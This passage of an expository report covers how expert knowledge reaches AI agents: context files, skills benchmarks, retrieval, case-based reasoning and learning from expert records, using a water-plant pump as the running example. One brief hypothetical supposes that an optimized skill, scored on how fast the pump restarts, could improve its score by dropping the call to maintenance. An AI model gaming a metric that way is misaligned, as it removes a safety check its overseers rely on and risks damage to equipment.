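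| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| Recipient has trouble making new practices routine | -0.25 |

The three largest weights are for what Szulanski calls knowledge barriers. The source's unwillingness to share, a common complaint among managers, has almost no weight. The negative number at the bottom surprised him. He suggests that units good at making practices routine also have firmer old habits to unlearn, and he surveyed them only four to eight months after they began using the new practice.

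The study supports its ranking of barriers better than its exact numbers. Because of missing answers, the main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires. A second analysis, which used 142, found the same top three barriers but ranked the others differently. The study also correlates people's opinions, so people in a unit that struggled with a practice may have decided afterward that they had lacked the background.

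Szulanski's choice of companies probably made motivation look less important than it usually is. He studied only companies that had strong incentives to transfer practices and were already trying to, and he acknowledges that abandoned transfers were hard to find. An expert who refuses to share may prevent a transfer from starting, which would keep it out of his data. A difficult relationship may also partly reflect a lack of motivation, although he counts it as a knowledge barrier. The safest reading is that once people have agreed to share, most of the remaining difficulty is in understanding.

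NASA had problems with both motivation and understanding. A bonus or a promise of anonymity might ease people's fear that sharing a lesson will hurt their careers, but neither would help a manager who can't tell whether a lesson from another mission applies to hers. At Xerox, putting names on tips motivated technicians to share them, and their common training had already solved most of the problem of understanding.

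### What a successor brings to the document

Eureka's tips could be short because their readers already knew the machines. Most working documents also rely on what their readers already know. To follow "Check the pump after a frost", a reader has to know which pump, what a check involves and how a healthy motor sounds. Szulanski's questions about background cover much of this knowledge. He asked whether the receiving unit had a common language for the practice and the skills to carry it out, and whether its members knew who could help when something went wrong. In a question about the transfer itself, he asked whether the unit had known what to ask.

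Los Alamos now supplies the background along with the documents. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to preserving and sharing knowledge, with articles on its weapons archive and its training. It also reports that more than 100 employees have completed a master's program in engineering at Texas A&M University. After such training, a new engineer has a better chance of understanding one of the Rocky Flats notebooks, and she can ask a colleague about anything she doesn't understand.

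A new operator at the water plant knows less than the veteran's notes assume, but he can learn what they leave out. He reads her warning about cold mornings and asks how cold. He stands beside her while she listens to the pump and notices that she has put her hand on the rail. After he restarts the pump too soon, she tells him what he missed. Later he can ask the rest of the crew, who worked with her for years and remember some of what she did.

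An agent probably knows more about pumps in general than any new hire, but it has never been in that pump room, and it can ask how cold is too cold only if its harness lets it contact someone who knows. After the veteran retires, there may be nobody left who can answer. An AI copy of her built from her messages and interviews could draw only on what she had already put into words. The plant would learn more by having her correct the agent's advice throughout her last winter before retiring.

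## Written instructions for agents: context files and skills

The simplest way to give an agent the veteran's warning is to put it in a file that the agent reads. Programmers already do this. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public software projects with a context file. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found about two million skills in public collections, including some duplicates. Experiments on whether such files help have produced very different results.

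### What the model receives, and when

The harness puts the whole context file into the model's input at the start, whatever the task, and keeps it there at every later step. The developer-written files in Gloaguen and colleagues' study averaged 641 words, or roughly 850 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes).

A skill loads in stages, and *Knowledge Activation* gives the usual sizes. At the start, the model sees only the skill's name and a short description, which take about 100 tokens. If the description seems to fit the task, the agent opens the main file, SKILL.md, which the published standard recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. The agent opens the skill's other files or runs its scripts only when it needs them. In Li and colleagues' large sample, the median SKILL.md had about 1,200 tokens.

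*Knowledge Activation* was written by an employee of Yahoo, where engineers have a collection of 87 skills. The skills' names and descriptions would take up about 8,700 tokens, while 87 full files of median length would take up about 104,000. Loading only the names and descriptions uses less context, but the agent then has to recognize from a line or two that it needs a skill, which gets harder as the collection grows.

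A skill for the pump at the water plant might look like this:

```
---
name: restart-tank-pump
description: Steps for restarting the tank pump after its alarm clears.
  Load before any restart, even if the alarm light is off.
---

The alarm can clear while the fault remains. A pipe drips on the
sensor, and in cold weather ice jams it.

1. Run scripts/pump_status.py to get the air temperature, last
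   night's low and the tank level.
2. If either temperature is below freezing, or anyone reports ice on
   the housing, call maintenance and wait for an answer.
3. Otherwise, restart the pump.

If maintenance does not answer and the tank is over 90% full, ask the
shift supervisor whether to restart. Do not decide this yourself.

This applies only to the tank pump. If someone moves the dripping
pipe, ask maintenance whether to keep step 2.
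Past false alarms and repair costs: references/incidents.md
```

The file takes up a little over 200 tokens. Its description has to mention restarts, because the agent sees only the description until it opens the file. The body begins with the reason for the warning, so the agent might handle a case the steps leave out, such as ice left from a frost two nights ago. The script reads the plant's instruments, so nobody has to describe the weather to the agent. The file doesn't mention the sound of the motor, because the veteran has never been able to describe it.

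### Context files that agents followed without much benefit

Gloaguen and colleagues built 138 tasks from real changes to 12 Python projects whose developers had added a context file. Each task was to fix a bug or add a feature, and an agent succeeded if its code passed a set of tests. Four agents attempted every task under three conditions: with no context file, with the developers' file, and with a file that the agent's own software had generated from the code.

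The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average (p = 0.21), and the machine-written files lowered it by 2% (p = 0.37). Neither change was statistically significant. The effect on cost was clearer. Machine-written files made a task 23% more expensive on average, and developers' files made it as much as 19% more expensive.

The agents took the files into account. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which helps explain the extra cost.

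Much of the text probably duplicated what an agent could find without it. Eight of the 12 developer-written files and most of the machine-written ones included an overview of the project. Yet agents with a context file reached the code they had to change in no fewer steps than agents without one. One model took extra steps to find and reread the context file, although the harness had already put it in the input.

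The study may understate what a good context file can do. Many of the original task descriptions were too vague to test, so the researchers had a language model rewrite them with precise specifications. On a real project, an agent might have had to get some of that detail from the context file. The tests also checked whether the code worked, not whether it followed the project's conventions, which many context files exist to explain. Models also see so much Python in training that they may already know the usual tools.

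*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with newer models. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex, worked on 17 tasks from three Python projects, for 288 scored runs in total. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of its runs without the context file and 55.6% with it, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. In a third condition, the agents could look up project notes as they worked, which made no clear difference either.

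Khatri then examined runs in which the agent's code failed only a few tests. In one task, the program had to renew its login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. Khatri concluded that such errors came from a lack of programming skill, which a file of facts about the project could not supply.

One line in a context file, a warning that the project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, seemed to change how an agent worked. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt with the file, compared with 3.67 times without it, and finished about 23% sooner. But this result comes from only five tasks, and Codex saved no time.

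The experiment was too small to settle whether context files help. Khatri calculated that it had a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. The experiment also used the projects' existing general-purpose files, so it didn't test files written for a particular kind of task.

### Skills that raised success rates

Li and colleagues tested files of that more specific kind. Their benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, and they estimate that 81 would take a specialist more than an hour. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times with human-written skills available and three times without. They used automatic tests to determine whether each run passed. Each skill had to apply to a class of problems, and reviewers rejected any that contained the answer to a benchmark task.

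Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Because an agent that already passes half the tasks has less room to improve than one that passes a fifth, the researchers also calculated a normalized gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the skills achieved:

normalized gain = (rate with skills - rate without) / (100 - rate without)

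Using the averages, the normalized gain is 16.6 / 66.1, or 25.1%, so skills eliminated about a quarter of the failures. The reported figure is 25.5% because it is the average of the normalized gains for each combination. Normalizing can change which of two models gained more. In the OpenHands harness, MiniMax M2.7 gained 16.8 points from a starting score of 18.1%, and GPT-5.5 gained 15.8 points from 51.5%. The normalized gain was 20.5% for MiniMax and 32.6% for GPT-5.5.

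The gains also varied by field.

| Field | Gain in points | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
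| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialized procedures that are rare in training data. This is plausible, but they did not measure how rare the procedures are, and some fields have only a few tasks.

In one task, agents had to identify which river stations were at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised their statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the statistical distribution the US Geological Survey uses for this purpose and explained how to apply it, they passed 68.5% of the time. The method is a published standard, so it was probably in the models' training data. Like Ryle's weak chess player, the agents seem to have been unable to tell which method fitted the problem, and for this class of problem an expert could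 name the right one in a sentence.

The average gain is probably higher than most organizations would see. Reviewers favored tasks where skills help by rejecting those where skills made no measurable difference. They also chose good skills, which averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general.

Short, focused skills did better than exhaustive ones. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. The five tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7. But these comparisons are between different tasks, not between long and short versions of the same skill, so some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves.

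On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did slightly worse with skills. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, which could be chance. In some transcripts, the agent followed an elaborate procedure from the skill when a simpler method would have worked, or used a recommended tool that it could not debug. Li and colleagues blame skills that give one correct procedure but not the cases where it doesn't apply, and recommend adding those cases and a simpler fallback. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline had a similar fault. The benchmark provides little other evidence about when an agent should set an instruction aside, because its tests were designed to reward finishing the task.

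### Skills that agents wrote for themselves

If models could write their own skills, nobody would have to interview veteran employees. Li and colleagues tested whether they could, using three of the 18 combinations. One session of the agent read the task and wrote a skill without solving it, and a new session then attempted the task with that skill. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than those of the same agents with no skill.

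Some of these skills contained mistakes written as facts. In a task about a 3D scan, the first session guessed that the measurements were in millimeters, and it wrote a skill with a warning about the units and a script to convert them. The next session ran the script without question and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimeter reading as well, so the scan's units may have been ambiguous.

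Bad content explains at most part of the drop. In 10 of 12 transcripts the researchers examined, the agent never opened the skill, so its success rate should have been about the same as without one. In other runs, writing the skill took effort away from the task. The drop also varies between experiments. It was 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, cited in the survey of agent skills *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), and 2.6 points in a later experiment with a newer model. None of these experiments found an average benefit from asking a model to write a skill from its existing knowledge before it has tried the task.

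### What the text has to add

Written instructions seem to help when they add something the model could not find or infer, which would explain most of these results. An overview of a project's folders adds little, because the agent can search them. A warning that the tests take 20 minutes saves the agent from finding out by waiting. The flood skill pointed agents to a method they were not choosing on their own. A skill that an agent writes before attempting a task contains only what the model already knew or guessed, so it should not help if this explanation is right.

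Other differences between the studies could explain part of the contrast. A context file has to serve every task in a project, whereas a skill addresses one kind of task. SkillsBench's reviewers also selected tasks on which skills helped, which Gloaguen and colleagues did not do. Even for software engineering, the SkillsBench gain was 11.6 points. A better test would be to remove from one file only the lines that an agent could work out from the project, then check whether success stayed the same while costs fell.

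Consistent with this explanation, Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include only instructions that the project's existing documents lack, such as unusual conventions. The search template that the coding agent missed in the *PRAXIS* experiment would qualify, as would a note about the dripping pipe, but an instruction to read the pump's manual would not. Undocumented knowledge usually qualifies because the agent can't look it up in a file, although it can sometimes infer a convention from examples.

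### Improving a skill automatically

An agent can write much better skills if it can see how they perform. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 83 SkillsBench tasks with Codex and GPT-6 Luna, a newer model than any in the original study. The agent passed 45.5% of runs with no skill, 42.9% with skills it had written in advance, 56.4% with the human-written skills, and 60.7% with skills optimized by the paper's method.

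The method starts from a skill with no specific advice. An optimizing agent has another agent use the skill on practice tasks, then reads the record of what that agent did and which tests failed. The optimizing agent writes one or two revised versions, each with a prediction of what will improve and what result would prove the prediction wrong. It then runs the new versions, has a separate agent review them, and picks one to keep or develop further. It can try up to four versions of each skill.

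One task was to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files. All 60 individual parts passed their tests, but a file that combined several parts failed. The optimizing agent traced the failure to how the parts were grouped and positioned. It added a script and two rules to the skill, which then passed all five final trials.

Tao and colleagues also had the optimizing agent use the same procedure to improve its own instructions. Without that step, the optimized skills reached 55.9%, about the same as the human-written ones.

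The human authors had to write skills for a whole class of problems and could not include anything specific to one benchmark task, while the optimizer tuned a separate skill for each task and could read the practice tasks' tests and reference solutions. Human-written skills still did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. The agent never solved some tasks without a skill but solved them at least 40% of the time with a human-written one. With optimized skills, it solved these tasks in only 29.2% of runs. This comparison favors the human authors because the tasks were selected for the success of their skills, but it suggests that they knew things the optimizer did not discover.

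Few organizations have this kind of feedback for most of their work. Tao and colleagues limit their method to areas where software can score the results reliably. A company could probably use it for code that has good tests, or for matching invoices to payments with past results known to be right. Building the tests is harder than running the method, which takes modest computing (about 8.7 million input tokens per skill, most of which the model had already processed and stored).

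At the water plant, nobody can restart the pump on twenty icy mornings to see which version of the skill damages it least. Damage may also take weeks to appear, and no reference solution shows how much risk of a flood is acceptable. If the plant scored the agent on how quickly the pump was running again, removing the call to maintenance could improve the score. The veteran could instead judge the agent's decisions on recorded mornings, as she did with the ripple-down rules, but she would have to judge several runs of every version.

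### The cost to senior staff

When an agent lacks local knowledge, the most experienced people usually correct it. *Knowledge Activation* calls this burden the "institutional knowledge tax". A skill can replace many corrections with one, but the same people have to write or at least check it.

Yahoo's collection shows how an organization can write skills with less effort. Contributors mostly rewrote existing security standards, deployment guides and similar documents for agents. With a good source document, an agent could draft a new skill in minutes, and the contributor then revised it until it passed a review. Each change had to meet 24 criteria, such as correct steps and a cited source. In the project's first 57 days, the team merged 68 sets of changes and dealt with 26 user reports of gaps.

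These figures don't separate building the collection from maintaining it, and 57 days is too short to show how quickly the skills go out of date. The benefits are also uncertain. In a survey reported by a Yahoo employee, 67 of the company's roughly 2,000 engineers responded, and those who used the skills estimated that they saved an average of 2.6 hours a week. The veteran's warning about the pump would take more work to capture than one of Yahoo's skills, because there is no document to start from.

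Skills are easier to edit than the rules of an expert system. DEC trained future maintainers for about a year, while anyone at the water plant who can write clearly could correct the pump skill. If half of Yahoo's skills needed revision each year, as half of XCON's rules did, Yahoo would have to revise fewer than one skill a week, although each skill contains far more than one rule.

The effects of an edit are harder to predict, however. A rule-based program gives the same answer given the same facts and rules, and a maintainer can trace which rules it used. The effect of a skill also depends on the model and the harness. With the same skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 60.8% of Li and colleagues' tasks in one harness and 52.8% in another. A skill may therefore need retesting after a software update, even if nobody has edited it.

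MYCIN's developers reran old cases overnight after changing a rule, and the plant could rerun recorded mornings after changing an instruction. Running each morning with and without an instruction would also show which instructions no longer make a difference, so that staff could delete them and keep the file short. Somebody would first have to record the right decision for each morning, preferably while the veteran still works there. Old cases also can't show that the plant has changed, which is partly why the pump skill names the dripping pipe. Whoever moves the pipe can search for it and find the instruction that depends on it.

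## Retrieving documents and past cases when the agent needs them

A skill has to be short, and somebody has to write it. The water plant also has twenty years of repair reports, shift logs, emails and chat messages. Nobody will condense all of these into skills, and they would not all fit in a model's input. With retrieval, an agent can search them during a task and read only the passages that seem relevant.

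### From a question to a passage

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into chunks, often of a few hundred words, so that a search can return one paragraph of a long report. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors.

When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and compares its vector with those of the chunks. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which Marom (2025), in *A General Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Multimodal Case-Based Reasoning Applications*, defines for two vectors a and b as:

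similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The software computes a · b by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. It then divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so that only their directions affect the result.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the question "Can I restart the pump now that the alarm is off?" becomes (0.8, 0.6), and a report of a false alarm becomes (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so their similarity score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A canteen notice at (-0.6, 0.8) scores 0. The software ranks the chunks by score and adds the text of the top 10 or 20 to the model's input, along with the question. The model's weights stay the same, so the plant can update the information the agent uses by editing a document.

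Keyword search is older and ranks chunks by the words they share with the question. BM25, the standard method, gives rare words more weight than common ones. An agent can also search the way a person would, by looking through folders, opening files and trying another search term if the first returns no results.

### Retrieving solved cases

In the 1980s, some AI researchers built programs that reasoned from solved cases instead of rules. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a drilling engineer who has been through two blowouts. When his measurements start to resemble those from one of them, he remembers a mistake he made then and avoids repeating it. They cite research in which experts solved problems mainly by recalling past cases. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, adds a practical reason for storing cases, noting that experts who resist attempts to extract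 rules from them are often eager to tell their "war stories".

Aamodt and Plaza divide the method into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. Suppose the pump's alarm clears on a mild morning while the housing is still iced. The program retrieves the most similar past case, perhaps a freezing morning when the veteran called maintenance. It reuses her solution, changing it if the two mornings differ in a way that matters. To revise the solution, somebody tries it or asks an expert to judge it, then repairs it if it was wrong. The program retains the corrected case for next time.

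Adapting an old solution was difficult because the rules for it required the same expert knowledge that developers had hoped to avoid eliciting. According to Leake, many systems dropped this step and became "retrieve and propose" systems, leaving adaptation and judgment to a person. Language models have made adaptation much easier, since they can read an old case in ordinary prose and work out how the new one differs.

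Retrieval systems still usually lack the revision step. Marom finds that retrieval with a language model covers the first two steps, but revising and retaining "cannot be handled generally", because software often can't check whether the model's solution was wrong. He mentions one exception, machine learning tasks, where a program can score a solution on test data. Memento, an agent memory described in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026), also relies on scores. It stores each past situation with the action taken and the reward that followed, without retraining the model.

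The plant has no such score on the morning of the restart. If the agent restarts an iced pump and the motor runs, it may store the case as a success. If a bearing failed three weeks later and nobody connected the failure to the restart, the agent would retrieve its own mistake as a precedent on the next icy morning.

### Searching company records

Companies rarely release their internal records, so researchers test retrieval on simulated ones. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate about 500,000 chat messages, emails, tickets, meeting transcripts and other documents for an invented technology company. They misfiled some documents and added near-copies with altered facts. They compared three search methods on 500 questions, with GPT-5.4 writing the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for all questions and for four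 of the ten question types.

| Type of question | Number | Keyword search | Vector search | Agent searching files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, one document needed | 175 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 65.7 |
| Worded differently from the document | 125 | 44.8 | 32.8 | 42.4 |
| Documents conflict | 20 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Answer is not in the records | 20 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All types | 500 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |

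Keyword search did best overall, but the agent gave more complete answers. Its answers included 61.1% of the required facts, compared with 56.0% for keyword search, though it could spend up to ten minutes on a question. Both keyword and vector search found fewer of the right documents as the collection grew from 5,000 to 500,000 documents.

*MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,613 questions about 7,140 simulated records, including slides and charts. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 52.6% correctly when given the top 10 records from the search, 68.0% with the top 50 and 75.9% with the top 100. Much of the difficulty was in finding the right records, since the top 10 contained only 41.3% of those needed and the top 100 only 64.8%.

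An older experiment, *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025), separates searching from reasoning more clearly. It gave agents 39,190 simulated company items to search. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 25.4 out of 100 when it had to find the evidence itself and 85.8 when it was given the evidence. Current models probably search better, but they still can't use a repair report they don't find.

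Simulated records also differ from real ones. Sun and colleagues note that model-written chats stay on topic far more than real conversations do. All three tests also use factual questions, while the agent at the pump has to decide what to do.

### When nobody wrote it down

If the veteran never recorded the false alarms, no search will find them. At best, the agent can notice the gap and ask someone.

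In the test by Sun and colleagues, all three systems recognized every question that the records could not answer. Lee and colleagues got worse results on 87 such questions. They had made some of these by changing one detail of an answerable question, so the records probably contained a near match. With 10 records, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model overall, recognized only 65.5% of the 87 questions, while Gemini 3.8 Flash recognized 87.4%. Gemini's score fell to 74.7% with 50 records, perhaps because the extra text contained more near matches. In *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark based on real workplace queries, the best rate of correctly declining to answer was 42.7%.

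The question about the pump is harder than most of these, because a search for restart instructions finds an answer in the manual that looks complete.

### When the agent does not look

Some systems search automatically for every question. An agent that decides for itself when to search may not search, like the coding agent in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. An agent with skills must similarly decide whether to open one.

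*Skill-Use* (Han, Xu et al., 2026) measured how often agents open the right skill, using 79 public skills and 177 tasks. In the Claude Code harness, GPT-5.5 opened it in 97% of runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 32%. Once they had opened it, GPT-5.5 followed 63% of the required steps and DeepSeek 59%, weighted by importance, so DeepSeek's main weakness was recognizing that it needed the skill.

The researchers then added irrelevant skills to make libraries of 10, 20 and 30. Most of the drop in performance came as the library grew from one skill to ten. The agents seldom picked a wrong skill; more often they opened none. In a separate comparison in the Codex harness, putting the full skill in the model's input from the start made models more likely to use it, and the models that had used skills least often gained most. The plant could have the harness load the pump skill before every restart, so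 that the agent doesn't have to decide whether to open it.

Opening the right skill did not always help. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs in which the agent opened the right skill with runs of the same model on the same task without any skills. Agents did better with the skill if they followed it closely, and worse if they followed it poorly. Han and colleagues think that following part of a procedure is worse than not having it, because the agent commits to a tool or format that it then fails to use properly. But a run that went wrong for some other reason could also have scored low on both following the skill and completing the task.

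Larger skill libraries need a search tool. In *Graph-of-Skills* (2026), listing every skill for the agent used an average of 5.84 million tokens with a library of 2,000, while vector search used 1.24 million at most. But search can miss the right skill. In *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries*, Kolluru and Sportsman (2026) combined keyword and vector search over 690 skills, and the right skill appeared in the top five results for 73.5% of 117 realistic requests.

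### SkillBuffBench and agent memory

Li and colleagues' 16.6-point gain from skills came from tests in which a person had already chosen the right skills. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this gain an upper bound and designs an experiment to measure how much of it remains when an agent has to choose the skills itself.

Dong and colleagues plan to have each agent attempt every task with no skill, with a hand-picked skill, and with an installed library from which it must choose. The difference between the first two conditions will show the value of a skill's content, and the difference between the last two will show what the agent loses by having to find the skill itself. They will run 11 models in each of four harnesses on four research tasks, two in materials science and two in biology. With three skill conditions, memory on or off, and three repeats, that makes 3,168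 runs.

An agent that remembers how it solved a task may no longer need the skill. Claude Code, for example, writes notes for itself and reloads them in later sessions. With memory on, the agents in this experiment can use memories of their earlier successes. The design does not provide for memories of failures, which case-based reasoning also stored, as warnings.

Dong and colleagues have published the design but no results, because the runs are still in progress. Four tasks will be too few to show how skills perform in most jobs, however many times the agents repeat them. But one task tests a kind of judgment that few benchmarks cover. The agent receives microscope images of a ball of cells and has to work out which measurements the images can support. It fails outright if it reports a volume from a flat image.

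### When the note uses different words

The veteran's only record of the problem might be a line in the shift log: "P3 lying again, drip's frozen." If an agent searches for "tank pump alarm cleared restart", its query shares no words with that line. Vector search, which compares meanings, may also miss it, because nothing in the embedding model's public training data connects "P3" with this plant's tank pump.

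The differently worded questions in Sun and colleagues' test were meant to favor vector search, but it got only 32.8% of them right, compared with 44.8% for keyword search. The researchers suggest that embedding models have seen too little company jargon. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) reports a better result on company slide decks, where adding vector search brought the largest single improvement. Employees asked questions such as "what drove the decline", which rarely matched the wording of a slide. But the existing system relied on structured lookup, so the improvement does not show that vector search beats a good keyword search.

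A list of the crew's nicknames for equipment would help either method. An agent could look up the tank pump, find that people call it P3, and search again.

### When two notes conflict

Suppose the veteran wrote a note in March advising people to call maintenance on freezing mornings, and a fitter wrote in October that he had moved the pipe and the pump was now fine in frost. Similarity search ranks notes by how closely they match the question, regardless of whether they are still true. It might return only the older note, or both without indicating which is current. The October date suggests that the fitter's note replaces the veteran's, unless the fitter was working on a different pump.

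With 10 records, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 36.3% of Lee and colleagues' questions about conflicts between sources and 32.5% of those about how a record had changed over time. With 50 records, both figures rose to about 55%, so part of the problem was missing evidence. In one case, though, the available evidence showed that a team had moved a deadline from September 1 to September 2, and the model gave the new date even when asked for the earlier one.

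The three systems that Sun and colleagues tested did better on conflicts, scoring 60% to 90%, but there were only 20 conflict questions. According to Lee and colleagues, that test accepts only the latest value as correct, whereas theirs also includes questions about earlier values. An agent at the plant may need both the latest and earlier values, for example to understand why someone called maintenance last winter.

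The skill memory in *Learning by Doing* (2026) leaves retired versions and skills with unresolved conflicts out of its search results. This keeps an agent from following withdrawn instructions, but a person or program first has to notice the conflict. At the plant, hiding both notes until somebody resolved the conflict could also backfire, because the agent would find only the manual and restart the pump. It would be safer to show the agent both notes and have it ask maintenance whether the pipe has moved.

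### Expert Mind

*Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) proposes using retrieval to preserve what experts in the energy sector know before they retire. An interviewer would question the expert in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes and record her thinking aloud as she worked. Software would transcribe the recordings, and a language model would extract facts, decision criteria, signs of trouble and lessons from the transcripts and her existing documents. The expert would check each item before it was stored, much as Xerox's technicians reviewed Eureka's tips. Colleagues could then ask a chat program questions, and it would cite the items behind each answer.

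Nobody has tested the system. Cervera, an independent researcher, has set a target of more than 85% accuracy. He plans a pilot with 5 to 10 people, in which the expert would rate a sample of the answers. He also proposes comparing how quickly new employees learn the job with and without the system, which would better test whether it helps people do the work.

Cervera acknowledges that experts who struggle to put what they know into words would contribute less, and that the design does not cover what a team knows collectively. He says the aim is to preserve tacit knowledge, but a search would return only text, not the sound of the motor. The design also does not solve the problem of revising items later. The veteran could approve every item before she left, but she would not be there to correct them when somebody moved the pipe.

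## Learning from records of expert work: extracted guidance and fine-tuning

Interviews, skills and searchable notes all depend on what an expert has put into words. But the water plant's logs also show what the veteran did. For each cleared alarm, they record the date, air temperature, tank level, and whether she restarted the pump or called maintenance. With enough of these cases, a program can look for the pattern in her decisions without her having to explain them.

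### Soybean rules from experts and from cases

In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky published a direct comparison of the two approaches for diagnosing soybean diseases. They wrote one set of rules from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they diagnosed plants. A learning program produced the other set from a few hundred plants that pathologists had already diagnosed. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, describes the resulting expert system and gives the scores of both sets on 340 cases.

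The pathologists' rules separated important signs from supporting ones. For powdery mildew, the important signs were a date in August or September, abnormal leaves, and mildew on the upper surface of the leaf. The supporting signs were low rainfall and a temperature that was normal or higher. The researchers gave the important signs 80% of the weight. A plant with all three important signs and one of the two supporting signs therefore scored:

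0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

The system scored every disease in this way and suggested the one with the highest score, along with any others within 0.2 of it.

| Result on 340 cases | Rules from pathologists | Rules from cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Right disease among those suggested | 96.9% | 100% |
| No disease suggested | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases suggested | 2.90 | 2.64 |

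The pathologists' rules nearly always suggested the right disease but often ranked another one above it. The pathologists evidently knew the signs, and the difficulty was weighing them against each other. The researchers may be partly to blame, because they had simply assumed the 80% and 20% weights. MYCIN's experts also found numbers harder to supply than rules.

The learned rules were accurate but sometimes odd. The rule for purple seed stain, a disease that turns seeds purple, had two alternative sets of conditions. One set required normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, but it did not require the seeds to be purple, which is what a pathologist would look for. Those conditions were enough to separate the disease from the others in the study, but they could wrongly match a disease outside the study that also damaged the seeds.

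Learning from cases also relied on expert help that the scores don't reflect. Pathologists had diagnosed the examples, and somebody had to choose the 41 features that described each plant. Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, add that the learning program had received background knowledge from experts.

Ben-David and Mandel compared the approaches without that help by asking business students to grade 100 imaginary lecturers, each described by four ratings. The students then wrote rules to reproduce their grades. Most finished the grading in under 20 minutes but needed more than an hour for the rules, and only 14 completed both tasks. For each student, the researchers trained a small neural network on 70% of the grades and had it predict the rest. The networks predicted better than the students' own rules for all 14, with an average squared error of 0.32 against 1.27.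 However, the students were not experts, and nobody helped them improve a first draft of their rules, as a knowledge engineer would have.

A different program later also learned from the soybean cases and reached 97.1% accuracy, according to *Large Soybean Database* (1988), which documents a public version of the data.

However, the public data also had faults. In *Soybean data explanation*, Bloedorn (1992) relays a note by Marion Edwards, who had failed to reproduce the published results for the pathologists' rules. She found 144 plants that had fallen over but were listed in the file as having normal stems, and concluded that somebody had probably swapped "yes" and "no".

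Edwards could not tell whether the pathologists' rule or the learned rule for phyllosticta leaf spot was right. The pathologists' rule required normal or heavy rain, while the learned rule required normal or light rain. The public cases matched the learned rule, but another file from Michalski's group matched the pathologists' rule. A program that learns only from a file of cases will reproduce whatever the file contains, so someone who knows the plants still has to check the result.

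### Guidance from tutoring conversations

A language model can do something similar with records in ordinary prose, and write its findings as advice. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this on math tutoring. They used conversations between tutors and children in first to fifth grade, each ending when the child made a mistake. The records included the reply a novice tutor had given and the reply an expert teacher would have given instead. OpenAI's GPT-4o read 320 of these conversations and wrote down the steps the experts seemed to follow.

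An earlier research team had interviewed four expert tutors about the same task, using the same kind of interview as with the surgeons. The team's framework has three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. The last two steps each have a list of options. GPT-4o's version has eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, clarifying the concept, asking questions that lead the child to the mistake, and encouraging another attempt.

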